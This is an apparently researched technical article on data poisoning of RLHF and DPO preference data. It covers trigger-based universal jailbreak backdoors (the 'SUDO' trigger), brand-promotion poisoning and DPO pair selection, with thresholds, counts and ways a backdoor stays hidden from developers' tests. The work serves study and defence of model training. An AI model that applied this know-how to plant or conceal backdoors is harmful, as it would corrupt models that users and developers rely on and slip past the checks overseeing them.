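# How much poisoned preference data it takes to corrupt reinforcement learning from human feedback

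## How preference data trains a model, and what a poisoning rate measures

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Developers use it to teach things that are hard to write as rules, such as tone, helpfulness, and when to refuse. OpenAI credited RLHF when it announced ChatGPT, and other large developers have relied on it since. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats it as one part of post-training, the sequence of steps that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

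The judgements come from crowdworkers, contractors and sometimes users of the product. The developer doesn't know most of these people, and some of them could deliberately give false judgements. Researchers have tried to measure what share of the data must be false to corrupt the model, and their figures range from about 0.5% to 5% or more. Much of that range comes from studies measuring different things.

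### From example answers to a finished model

Training begins with a base model, which has learned only to continue text. The developer first trains it to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The SFT model can hold a conversation, but its answers are still unreliable.

Next the developer collects preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labelled as chosen and the other as rejected. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used such pairs to train assistants at Anthropic, and several poisoning experiments reuse their data. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes how the pairs were collected. A crowdworker wrote a prompt, the model produced two answers, and the worker marked the more helpful or the more harmless one, depending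 on the task. For the harmlessness task, workers were told to write prompts likely to draw harmful answers from the model.

This arrangement helps an attacker because the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. Rando and Tramèr (2023) point out in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that an attacker's harmful prompt also raises no suspicion, since the developer asked for harmful prompts.

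The pairs then train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for an answer and $r_\phi(x,y)$ for the score, where $\phi$ stands for the reward model's adjustable weights. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

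$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)}}{e^{r_\phi(x,y_1)} + e^{r_\phi(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_1) - r_\phi(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores counts. A gap of zero is a coin toss, a gap of 1 means that the judge picks the first answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%.

Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the labels in the data as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the loss

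$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

Here $D$ is the preference dataset, $y_c$ is the chosen answer, $y_r$ is the rejected one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the pairs in $D$. If the reward model already scores the better answer 2 points higher, the pair's loss is 0.13 with an honest label and 2.13 with the labels swapped. The formula doesn't distinguish dishonest labels from honest ones, so training treats the swapped label as evidence of a large error in the reward model and tries to correct it.

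The last step trains the policy, meaning the language model that users will talk to. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, writes its own answers to a set of prompts, and receives the reward model's score for each. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, then changes the policy's weights $\theta$ in pursuit of

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big].$$

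In this formula, $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the policy has made 100 times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.46 points of reward. The formula includes this penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text similar to its training data. Following Bai and colleagues, Rando and Tramèr assume that this step uses the same prompts that annotators wrote for the preference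 pairs, so an attacker's prompts appear here too.

Best-of-N is a simpler substitute for PPO. The policy generates N answers to each prompt, and the developer fine-tunes it on the answer that the reward model scores highest. Lambert calls this rejection sampling and uses "best-of-N" only for picking the top answer without any training.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model altogether. Their method, DPO, rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above has a known form: $\pi(y\mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Turn that round, and the reward equals $\beta \log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x))$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley-Terry uses only the gap between two answers to the same prompt,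 so the extra term cancels and the policy can stand in for the reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising this loss increases the policy's preference for the chosen answer over the rejected one, relative to the starting model. Under DPO, the policy trains directly on the answers in the dataset, including any that an attacker has relabelled, and generates none of its own during training.

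### Poisoning, triggers and backdoors

Poisoning means altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as the attacker wants. With preference pairs, the attacker usually flips labels, swapping the chosen and rejected answers. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, define the attack by a budget that lets the attacker flip any set of at most $K$ of the $N$ pairs. If the attacker uses the whole budget, the poisoning rate is $K/N$. They distinguish these flips, chosen to serve a single aim, from ordinary annotation noise, in which careless or ill-informed annotators mislabel pairs with no common purpose.

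Some attackers also change the prompt by adding a trigger, a string that switches on behaviour the attacker planted. This behaviour is called a backdoor, and it stays hidden when the trigger is absent. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the attacker adds the word "SUDO" to the end of a harmful prompt and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker aims to create a universal jailbreak backdoor, which makes the model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger, even on topics absent from the poisoned data. The model should stay as safe as before on prompts without the trigger, so that a developer who tests it in the normal way sees nothing wrong.

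### Why a trigger makes poisoning cheap

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 preference pairs about harmful requests, only five of them contain the trigger, and an attacker has flipped the labels on those five. The poisoning rate is 0.5%, but every pair that contains the trigger has a flipped label, so there are no clean pairs with the trigger to contradict them.

A toy reward model with two adjustable numbers shows this more exactly. The first, $a$, is the amount by which a harmless answer outscores a harmful one on an ordinary prompt. The second, $b$, is added to that gap only when the prompt contains the trigger, making the gap $a+b$. The 995 clean pairs push $a$ up and have no effect on $b$, while the five flipped pairs push $a+b$ down. With enough training, $a$ ends up high and $b$ falls below $-a$, so the model prefers harmless answers except when the prompt contains the trigger.

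If the same five flipped pairs contain no trigger, training can adjust only $a$. The 995 clean pairs push it up and the five flipped pairs push it down. The loss is smallest where $\sigma(a) = 0.995$, which puts $a$ at about 5.3, so the model still assigns a 99.5% probability to the harmless answer being preferred. The attacker would have to flip more than half the pairs in the dataset to make $a$ negative.

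Some theory supports the voting picture. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyses label flips without triggers for DPO on log-linear policies, a simplified class in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines each answer's probability. It proves that flipping one label shifts the training gradient (the direction in which the loss pushes the weights) by a fixed vector of length at most $2\beta$, whatever the policy's current weights, so each flip is a vote of limited size. For training to settle at the attacker's target policy, the flips must cancel the clean data's total gradient there, $g^{\dagger}$, which takes at least $\|g^{\dagger}\|/(2\beta)$ flips. Because $g^{\dagger}$ is a sum over the whole dataset, more clean pairs of the same kind require more flips. The paper also reports a 2025 result by Nika and colleagues for attackers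 who add new pairs, which shows that the number they must add grows in proportion to the original dataset.

Experiments agree on the direction but not on the one-half mark. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that untriggered flips under DPO needed a poisoning rate of as much as 25%, even with carefully selected pairs.

The toy model probably makes the attack look easier than it is. A real network has no ready-made $b$ and has to learn from the examples that the string matters, and that it reverses the preference for harmlessness rather than, say, the preference for short answers. Five examples would likely be too few; the smallest attack that Rando and Tramèr tried on a reward model used 212. Early in training, the clean pairs also work against the trigger, because a triggered prompt is still a harmful request and raising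 $a$ also raises $a+b$. Only five pairs in a thousand act on $b$ separately from $a$, so a short training run can stop before the trigger has any visible effect. The clean labels are also noisier than the example allows. A reward model that Rando and Tramèr trained on unpoisoned data agreed with the human label on only 73% of test pairs.

### What a quoted threshold depends on

Researchers use different denominators when they calculate a poisoning rate. Rando and Tramèr poison Anthropic's harmless-base set, the part of the data in which annotators judged harmlessness, and leave the helpfulness pairs out of the count. If a developer trained on both parts, the same number of poisoned pairs would be a smaller percentage of the data. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, use a separate rate for each training stage. Their SFT rate is a percentage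 of the 4,500 examples in which the model should refuse, rather than of all 24,500 SFT examples. A 2% rate therefore means 90 poisoned examples, or under 0.4% of the full SFT dataset.

Counts are easier to picture. The harmless-base set has 42,537 preference pairs, according to Pathmanathan and colleagues, who also poison it.

| Poisoning rate in harmless-base | Poisoned pairs (about) |
|---|---|
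| 0.5% | 212 |
| 1% | 425 |
| 3% | 1,276 |
| 4% | 1,701 |
| 5% | 2,127 |
| 10% | 4,253 |

(Rando and Tramèr's text mistakenly gives the 212-pair condition as "0.05%" in one place; 0.05% would be 21 pairs.) These counts are for flipped pairs, and flipping doesn't change the size of the dataset. Adding 2,127 new pairs would also be 5% poisoning relative to the original dataset, but 4.8% relative to the enlarged one.

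The stage at which corruption is measured matters even more than the denominator. Rando and Tramèr found that 0.5% was enough to corrupt the reward model, but the backdoor appeared in the PPO-trained policy only at about 5%. People quote both figures as the amount of poison RLHF can tolerate. Results also depend on which other stages the attacker poisoned. Rando and Tramèr left the poisoned examples in the SFT data for simplicity, though they state that the attack works without this. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the stages separately and together, and got very different results from the same preference data depending on whether the SFT data was clean.

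Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. For a reward model, the usual test is accuracy on triggered pairs, the share in which the harmless answer still gets the higher score. An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the model now scores the harmful answer higher more often than not. Policies are harder to judge. Rando and Tramèr had theirs answer 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and scored the answers with a clean reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues also used a clean reward model, along with harmfulness ratings from 1 to 5 by GPT-4. Sanderson and colleagues read the answers themselves and reported an attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Scores and ratings change gradually as the poisoning rate rises, so the threshold depends partly on how large a change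 a reader counts as success. Pathmanathan and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr's 5% result as "at least 4%" in one place and as 3–4% in another.

The poisoning rate needed also depends on what the attacker knows. In most of their experiments, Rando and Tramèr flip a random subset of pairs, which is roughly what a dishonest crowdworker could manage. They also test an "oracle" attacker, who uses a clean reward model to find and flip the pairs with the widest gap between harmless and harmful answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues first train a clean DPO policy on the whole dataset to see which pairs are worth flipping. That requires the full dataset and a good deal of computing power, so a low threshold for selected pairs applies to a more capable attacker than the same threshold for random pairs.

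The last factor is the number of epochs, or passes over the data. Lambert says that training reward models for one epoch is the most common practice, since more passes risk overfitting. Rando and Tramèr ran PPO for one epoch in most of their experiments, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues report DPO results after two to five epochs. Over five epochs, the policy trains on each of 212 flipped pairs five times, or 1,060 times in total, but the poisoning rate is still 0.5%. In the toy model, these repetitions give $b$ time to overtake $a$.

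## Why 0.5% corrupts the reward model but the trained model needs about 5%

Both figures come from the same experiments, which Rando and Tramèr published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2024. They planted one kind of backdoor and looked for it first in the reward model, then in the policy that PPO trained against that reward model.

### The simulated annotator

In Rando and Tramèr's scenario, the attacker is an annotator who can influence training only through the preference pairs. Collecting new human judgements would have cost too much, so they simulated the annotator by editing part of harmless-base. They used Llama-2, a family of open-weight models from Meta, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. SFT used both the helpfulness and harmlessness data, while the reward model and PPO used only the harmlessness data. Each reward model was an SFT model with an extra layer that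 outputs a single score.

The attack assumes that PPO reuses the annotators' prompts, because otherwise the policy would never see the trigger during PPO and couldn't learn what it does. Bai and colleagues took only 137,000 of their PPO prompts from their preference data, and a language model wrote the other 369,000. If an annotator had put a trigger in 5% of the reused prompts and the language model hadn't copied it, the trigger would have appeared in about 1.4% of all the prompts.

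### The reward model

Rando and Tramèr tested each reward model on about 2,200 held-out pairs, with and without the trigger. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the harmless answer got the higher score.

| Poisoning rate in harmless-base | 7B, no trigger | 7B, trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.6 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 | 75.0 | 45.1 |
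| 1% | 74.6 | 42.3 | 75.8 | 42.0 |
| 3% | 74.1 | 38.2 | 76.4 | 29.5 |
| 4% | 74.0 | 30.4 | 76.0 | 31.4 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 | 77.0 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 | 75.2 | 28.4 |

(The paper's introduction gives the drop at 0.5% as 75% to 44%, which matches the average of the two sizes.)

A developer who tested these models without the trigger would see nothing wrong. The poisoned 7B models do slightly better than the clean one, and the worst 13B model loses 1.6 points. With 2,200 test pairs, accuracy varies by about a point by chance.

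Accuracy in the triggered columns has a floor. The clean 7B model agrees with the human label on 73% of pairs, so a model that reversed all its judgements would score 27%. At 10% poisoning, the 7B model scores 27.2%. Rando and Tramèr probably found diminishing returns above 5% because there were almost no judgements left to reverse.

At 0.5%, accuracy has fallen about two thirds of the way to that floor. The 7B model scores the harmful answer higher in 57.5% of triggered pairs. That counts as corruption if the test is accuracy below 50%, but the model's scores are still a poor guide to which answer is more harmful. If the test were accuracy near 30%, the threshold would be 3% or 4%, not far below the policy's. So part of the gap between 0.5% and 5% comes from a lenient test for the reward model. However, 0.5% is the lowest rate that Rando and Tramèr tried, and a lower rate might also push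 accuracy below 50%.

Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, which strongly affects PPO. Rando and Tramèr compared each pair's gap with and without the trigger and found that the two were strongly correlated in clean models. As the poisoning rate rose, the correlation turned negative, and the pairs with the largest gaps without the trigger tended to have the largest gaps in the wrong direction with it. A reward model trained on 5% poisoned data therefore pushes the policy harder than one trained on 0.5%, even on pairs that both get wrong.

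The attacker's choice of pairs to flip made little consistent difference. At 0.5% poisoning, the oracle attacker's pairs corrupted the reward model less than random pairs did (49.1% accuracy on triggered pairs, against 42.5%). At 3%, they corrupted it more (29.0% against 38.2%). Flipping only pairs about murder showed the same pattern, with 54.4% accuracy at 0.5% poisoning and 30.2% at 3%. Six other triggers, one of them a single dollar sign, gave results similar to the original trigger's.

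### The policy

Rando and Tramèr then ran PPO on 7B and 13B policies, using 7B reward models for both to save money. The policies answered the 224 test prompts by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A clean reward model scored the answers with the trigger removed from the prompt, so only the answer could affect the score.

After one pass of PPO, the backdoor was absent at 4% poisoning, present at 5% and stronger at 10% in both the 7B and 13B policies. The threshold in these runs therefore lies between 1,701 and 2,127 flipped pairs. The paper's sample answers to eight random test prompts show the same change. With the trigger present, both policies poisoned at 4% decline or dodge all eight requests. At 5%, the 13B policy complies with all eight, while several of the 7B policy's answers ramble or repeat themselves.

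Rando and Tramèr report that the average score on prompts without the trigger held steady as poisoning increased, which would keep the backdoor hidden. Their printed answers make this less convincing at 10% poisoning, where the 7B policy gives only an ellipsis in reply to all eight prompts without the trigger. An empty answer doesn't lower a harmlessness score, but a developer reading the output would probably notice. The policies trained with 5% poisoning don't do this, although even unpoisoned policies often reply "Sorry, what?" to a harmful request.

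To find out what PPO contributed, Rando and Tramèr trained 7B models on the 5% and 10% poisoned data with SFT alone. The trigger didn't unlock harmful answers to unseen prompts and topics. They conclude that the reinforcement learning stage makes the backdoor universal, even though it also blocks the backdoor at lower poisoning rates. This result may be specific to their data, in which the "harmful" answer is whichever of two sampled answers an annotator rejected, and some of those are mild. Sanderson and colleagues instead replaced refusals with fully compliant answers in their SFT data. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples this way gave an attack success rate of over 90% on held-out harmful questions before any preference training.

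### Poisoning rate or number of exposures

At a 3% poisoning rate, one pass of PPO leaves no universal backdoor in the 7B policy. Rando and Tramèr found that training for helpfulness as well as harmlessness didn't change that. Poisoning only prompts about murder produced a backdoor that worked well on that topic but had limited effect on others. A second pass of PPO also made the attack succeed, though the backdoor was weaker than the one at 5%.

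They infer from the second pass that the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts seen in training. Two passes at 3% produced a weaker backdoor than one pass at 5%, even though the policy saw about 20% more triggered prompts (about 2,550 versus 2,130, if each pass covers all of harmless-base).

| 7B policy | Reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs | Triggered prompts shown during PPO | Backdoor |
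|---|---|---|---|
| 3%, one pass | 38.2% | 1,276 | No |
| 4%, one pass | 30.4% | 1,701 | No |
| 5%, one pass | 28.2% | 2,127 | Yes |
| 3%, two passes | 38.2% | 2,552 | Yes, weaker than at 5% |
| 10%, one pass | 27.2% | 4,253 | Yes, stronger than at 5% |

This only weakly supports their inference, because the two runs differ in more than the number of exposures. The 3% policy trained against a reward model that still scored the harmless answer higher in 38.2% of triggered pairs, compared with 28.2% for the 5% policy. Its SFT data also contained less poison, and its second pass repeated the same 1,276 prompts instead of adding new ones. Any of these differences could have weakened the backdoor.

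The number of exposures better predicts whether a backdoor appears at all. The runs with 1,701 triggered prompts or fewer failed, and those with 2,127 or more succeeded. The reward model's accuracy doesn't separate successes from failures. At 4%, the reward model had almost completely reversed its preference on triggered pairs, yet the policy stayed clean. At 3% it had reversed less, but a second pass still corrupted the policy. Perhaps the number of exposures decides whether the backdoor appears and the rate affects how strong it gets, but five runs are too few to establish that. A better test would keep one poisoned reward model and one SFT model fixed and vary only the number of triggered prompts in PPO.

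A developer who adds machine-written prompts, as Bai and colleagues did, cuts the share of prompts that contain the trigger to about a quarter of what it was, but leaves their number unchanged. This would protect the policy if the attack depends on the share, but would do little if it depends on the number.

### Why corruption doesn't pass straight to the policy

Rando and Tramèr expected PPO to be harder to poison than SFT because the attacker has less control. An attacker who poisons SFT data writes the text that the model learns to imitate. Under PPO, the attacker can influence the prompts but can't write or label the policy's answers. DPO trains the policy directly on the attacker's preferred answers, and Sanderson and colleagues needed to poison only 2% of harmless-base to reach 100% attack success.

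Rando and Tramèr also point to exploration, since the policy must generate a harmful answer before it can be rewarded for it. In their account, a higher poisoning rate helps the attack because harmful answers are rewarded on more prompts and the reward model favours them with greater confidence.

A toy calculation, which is not from their paper, shows how slow the start can be. Suppose the policy has two possible answers to a triggered prompt, a harmful one with probability $q$ and a refusal with probability $1-q$. Let $q = \sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the number that training adjusts, and let the reward model score the harmful answer $\Delta$ points higher. The expected reward is $q\Delta$ plus a constant, and it changes with $z$ at the rate

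$$\frac{d}{dz}\,(q\Delta) = \Delta\, q(1-q).$$

With $\Delta = 1$, the slope is 0.25 when the policy complies half the time and about 0.01 when it complies 1% of the time. A policy that nearly always refuses rarely samples the higher-reward answer, so it learns about 25 times more slowly. Learning speeds up as $q$ rises, which would fit a backdoor that is invisible with 4% poisoned data and obvious with 5%.

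Clean prompts probably slow the process further. At a 5% poisoning rate, the other 95% of prompts have no trigger, and PPO trains the policy to refuse the harmful requests among them. A triggered prompt looks almost the same, so the policy will tend to refuse it too until it learns that the trigger makes a difference. This is a reason to expect the poisoning rate to matter as well as the number of exposures to the trigger, as Rando and Tramèr believe.

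The penalty for moving away from the starting model is a less likely obstacle. In the two-answer example, the best policy under the full PPO objective multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the harmful answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a gap $\Delta$ of 0.5, that factor is about 148, enough to raise a 1% chance of compliance to 60%. Bai and colleagues set their penalty at 0.001, a hundred times weaker. Even a mildly corrupted reward model could therefore corrupt the policy if PPO ran for long enough. One pass may be too short, which would also explain why the second pass helped at 3%.

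Poisoned SFT data makes the attack easier because the policy trains on the attacker's preferred answers to triggered prompts before reinforcement learning begins. Rando and Tramèr used poisoned SFT data in all their main experiments. They claim the attack also works with clean SFT data but give no figures. Sanderson and colleagues found near-zero attack success after clean SFT, even with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned.

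Differences between the tests could explain some of the gap. A reward model ranks two existing answers, and its accuracy changes whenever that ranking flips. Greedy decoding shows roughly the policy's most probable answer, so a policy whose chance of complying rose from 1% to 40% could look the same as one that hadn't changed. Sampling several answers per prompt might reveal a partial backdoor when 3% or 4% of the data is poisoned.

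*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar difference between ranking and writing with DPO, which uses no separate reward model. The attack was meant to make models express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. When 10% of the pairs were poisoned, the models learned the preference in those pairs, but it carried over only partly to their answers to new prompts.

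Rando and Tramèr's other hypothesis is that a training method that tolerates many noisy labels might also tolerate poisoned ones. Annotators often disagree, and Bai and colleagues found that their crowdworkers matched Anthropic's researchers on only about 63% of labels. But this doesn't explain the gap very well, because the reward model is the part that learns from the noisy labels, and 0.5% is enough to corrupt it. Noise might still protect the policy indirectly by keeping the differences between scores small, which would weaken the training signal for PPO.

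### How far the 5% figure carries

The 5% threshold comes from one training recipe, which Rando and Tramèr call brittle. Their policies sometimes degenerated into very short or endlessly repetitive text. In response, they adjusted the penalty and the length of training, and added degenerate answers to the reward model's data as rejected examples. Since the penalty and training length affect how far training moves a policy, another team's settings could well produce a different threshold.

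Later models from the same group suggest that backdoor strength can vary considerably even at a single poisoning rate. For a backdoor-hunting competition, Rando, Croce and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Report*, poisoned five 7B models at 25% "to ensure strong backdoors", each with its own trigger. Adding the trigger lowered the average harmlessness score by 7.6 points in the least affected model and 14.9 in the most affected. Given this variation, one run at 4% and one at 5% are weak evidence for a sharp boundary between them.

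Rando and Tramèr also used an existing preference dataset, whose answers came mostly from Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter models. They therefore couldn't choose prompts to suit the Llama-2 models they were attacking, or collect new judgements as the policy changed, which Bai and colleagues did roughly every week in part of their work. A malicious annotator in a real system could adapt to the model's answers and might need fewer poisoned pairs. New judgements from honest annotators could also weaken the backdoor, but only if some of their prompts happened to contain the trigger.

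The experiments assume no quality checks, which would make the attack harder. Rando and Tramèr suggest having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers, so the person who adds the trigger doesn't control the label. Bai and colleagues spot-checked workers' writing but didn't filter workers by the quality of their labels.

Poisoning 5% of the data, which Rando and Tramèr call "likely impractical" for an attacker, may be more feasible when the workforce is small. At one stage of Bai and colleagues' project, roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data, an average of about 4% each. Two such workers acting together could have poisoned more than 5% if nobody noticed that many of their prompts ended in the same word.

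## How the attacker's goal and the training algorithm change the figure

Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold applies when the developer trains with PPO and the attacker wants a hidden trigger that makes the model give harmful answers. The figure changes with the attacker's goal and the training algorithm. The most cited alternatives are "1–5%" for making a model promote or disparage something, and 0.5% for planting a backdoor through DPO.

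### Making a model mention a brand

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) used no trigger in *Best-of-Venom*. Their attacker wants the model to mention a named entity, favourably or unfavourably, when it answers ordinary questions. A company might want praise for its own product or criticism of a competitor's. They tested six entities (Coca-Cola, Pfizer, Shell, Planned Parenthood, refugees and Antifa) with both sentiments on two datasets, for 24 cases in total.

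The attacker adds new preference pairs and leaves the existing ones alone. PaLM 2, a Google language model, rewrote good answers from the dataset so that they mentioned the entity with the wanted sentiment. The attacker then built three kinds of pair:

- The wanted mention is chosen over an answer that annotators had rejected, which teaches the reward model to favour the entity.
- The wanted mention is chosen over a mention with the opposite sentiment.
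- The answer that annotators had rejected is chosen over a mention with the opposite sentiment, which teaches that no mention is better than the wrong one.

The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the policy 11 billion, both from Google's FLAN-T5 family. After supervised fine-tuning, the policy went through three rounds of best-of-N training, with 32 answers to each prompt.

The "1–5%" in the paper's abstract covers two quite different amounts of poisoned data. One dataset was Stanford Human Preferences, which takes its questions and answers from Reddit and often has many preference pairs for one prompt. The other was helpful-base, the helpfulness counterpart of Anthropic's harmless-base.

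| Dataset | Poison added | Clean data | Poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford, preference pairs | 3,500 | 348,718 | 1.0% |
| Stanford, SFT answers | 2,000 | 38,984 | 5.1% |
| helpful-base, preference pairs | 2,000 | 43,835 | 4.6% |
| helpful-base, SFT answers | 1,000 | 43,835 | 2.3% |

The 1% figure is easy to misread because 5.1% of the Stanford policy's SFT data was poisoned. SFT used only the best answer to each prompt, so it had far less clean data to dilute the poison.

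### How often it worked

Baumgärtner and colleagues called an attack successful if the answers the attacker wanted became more common over the three rounds and reached at least 10% by the end. By that test, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. Of the twelve promoting positive sentiment, nine ended above 95% and a tenth reached 93.4%. Negative sentiment was harder to produce. Seven of those twelve attacks succeeded, the best at 75.2%, and the other five ended at 3% or less.

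These percentages are based on the answer that the poisoned reward model ranked highest among those sampled for each test prompt. A user given a single unranked answer would probably see the entity less often, at least in the weaker cases.

Best-of-N can amplify a rare answer quickly. If 2% of a policy's answers contain the mention the attacker wants, a batch of 32 independent samples includes at least one such answer about 48% of the time. A poisoned reward model will usually score that answer highest, and the policy then trains on it. On helpful-base, the share of answers that mentioned refugees favourably rose from 3.1% after SFT to 20.2%, then 78.6% and finally 99.7%.

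Two measurements taken before best-of-N partly predicted whether an attack would succeed. The first was how often the reward model preferred an answer with the mention the attacker wanted to the original good answer. With one exception, every successful attack had a reward model that did so at least 82.8% of the time. The exception was negative mentions of Coca-Cola on helpful-base, which narrowly passed the 10% mark with a reward model at 71.4%. The second was how often the policy already produced the wanted mention after SFT. Every attack that started above 5.3% succeeded.

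Neither number separates all the successes from all the failures. Three of the six failures had reward models above 82.8%, and six of the 18 successes started below 5.3%. An attack can fail even with a strongly corrupted reward model. For favourable mentions of Coca-Cola on the Stanford set, the reward model preferred the wanted mention 94.0% of the time, but the policy began at 3.2% and reached only 6.1%. A low starting rate probably also held back negative sentiment on the Stanford set. The reward models there were almost as corrupted for negative mentions as for positive ones (88.5% against 91.2% on average), but after SFT the policies produced negative mentions about a third as often.

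This attack needed no trigger, but making a model harmful without one required flipping about 25% of preference pairs under DPO. The clean data probably explains most of the difference. Few clean pairs are likely to mention Shell or Pfizer, so the entity's name can work much like a trigger, except that it appears in the answer instead of the prompt.

This attack is easy to detect. A developer who read a handful of answers would notice that the policy praises Shell in nearly every one, including answers about caffeine or film-making. Baumgärtner and colleagues acknowledge that the attack can be too aggressive and suggest that a real attacker would want mentions only on certain prompts.

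### Chosen doses, not minimums

Baumgärtner and colleagues chose their doses in advance and did not look for the smallest one that would corrupt a policy, but they did try smaller doses on the reward model. The table gives the percentage of test comparisons in which the reward model preferred the answer the attacker wanted, averaged over entities and sentiments. "Mixed" means all three kinds of pair, and "mentions only" means only the pairs that set a wanted mention against a rejected answer.

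| Poisoned pairs | Wanted mention over original good answer | Wanted mention over opposite sentiment | Good answer over opposite sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| helpful-base, none | 22.2 | 49.7 | 77.8 |
| helpful-base, 2,000 mixed (4.6%) | 87.8 | 91.9 | 78.7 |
| helpful-base, 1,000 mixed (2.3%) | 86.2 | 57.5 | 20.6 |
| helpful-base, 1,000 mentions only (2.3%) | 99.6 | 61.5 | 0.6 |
| Stanford, none | 64.7 | 49.3 | 35.3 |
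| Stanford, 3,500 mixed (1.0%) | 89.8 | 91.7 | 70.9 |
| Stanford, 2,000 mixed (0.6%) | 78.7 | 83.8 | 61.0 |
| Stanford, 2,000 mentions only (0.6%) | 98.1 | 55.9 | 2.0 |

On helpful-base, halving the amount of poisoned data barely weakened the preference for the entity but removed most of the control over sentiment. The reward model then usually scored even a hostile mention of the entity above a good answer that didn't mention it. On the Stanford set, cutting the poisoned data to a little over half weakened the preference for the entity more than on helpful-base, and the control over sentiment less.

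An attacker who wants only publicity could use much less poisoned data. With mentions-only pairs at 0.6% of the Stanford set, the reward model almost always preferred responses that mentioned the entity, and did so more reliably than with the full mix of poisoned pairs. Most of the poisoned data in the full attack is needed to teach the sentiment. No policy was trained on any of these smaller amounts, so how often the finished model would resist is unknown.

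Part of the reward model's preference for poisoned answers is also unrelated to the target entity. The clean Stanford model already preferred the poisoned answers 64.7% of the time, perhaps because PaLM 2 writes more polished text than Reddit users do. On helpful-base, a rule that always picked the longer answer would have chosen the poisoned answer over the good one 76.8% of the time. When Baumgärtner and colleagues swapped each entity for a similar one, such as Pepsi for Coca-Cola, the poisoned models' preference fell by 24 points on helpful-base and 14 on the Stanford set, but a fair amount remained even though the answers no longer named the target.

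The paper suggests defending against the attack by taking the SFT data and the reward model's data from different sources. In a test, a clean reward model ranked the poisoned policy's answers. It picked few answers with the mentions the attacker wanted after SFT or one round of best-of-N, and began to select them only when most of the answers contained the entity. The test did not include training a policy on the clean model's choices, so it only approximates the defence. An attacker who poisoned both sources would also get around the defence.

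### Choosing which pairs to poison under DPO

Pathmanathan and colleagues went back to triggers and harmful answers, using the same harmless-base data as Rando and Tramèr but training with DPO. They report that 0.5% is enough, compared with 4–5% for PPO. Most of that drop comes from the attacker's choice of pairs. With random pairs, DPO also took about 4–5%, and at 10% poisoning it gave results similar to PPO's. (The 2% of random flips that was enough for Sanderson and colleagues depended on poisoned SFT data.)

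To choose the pairs, the attacker first trains a clean policy $\pi$ with DPO on the whole dataset and computes a margin for each pair:

$$m = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}.$$

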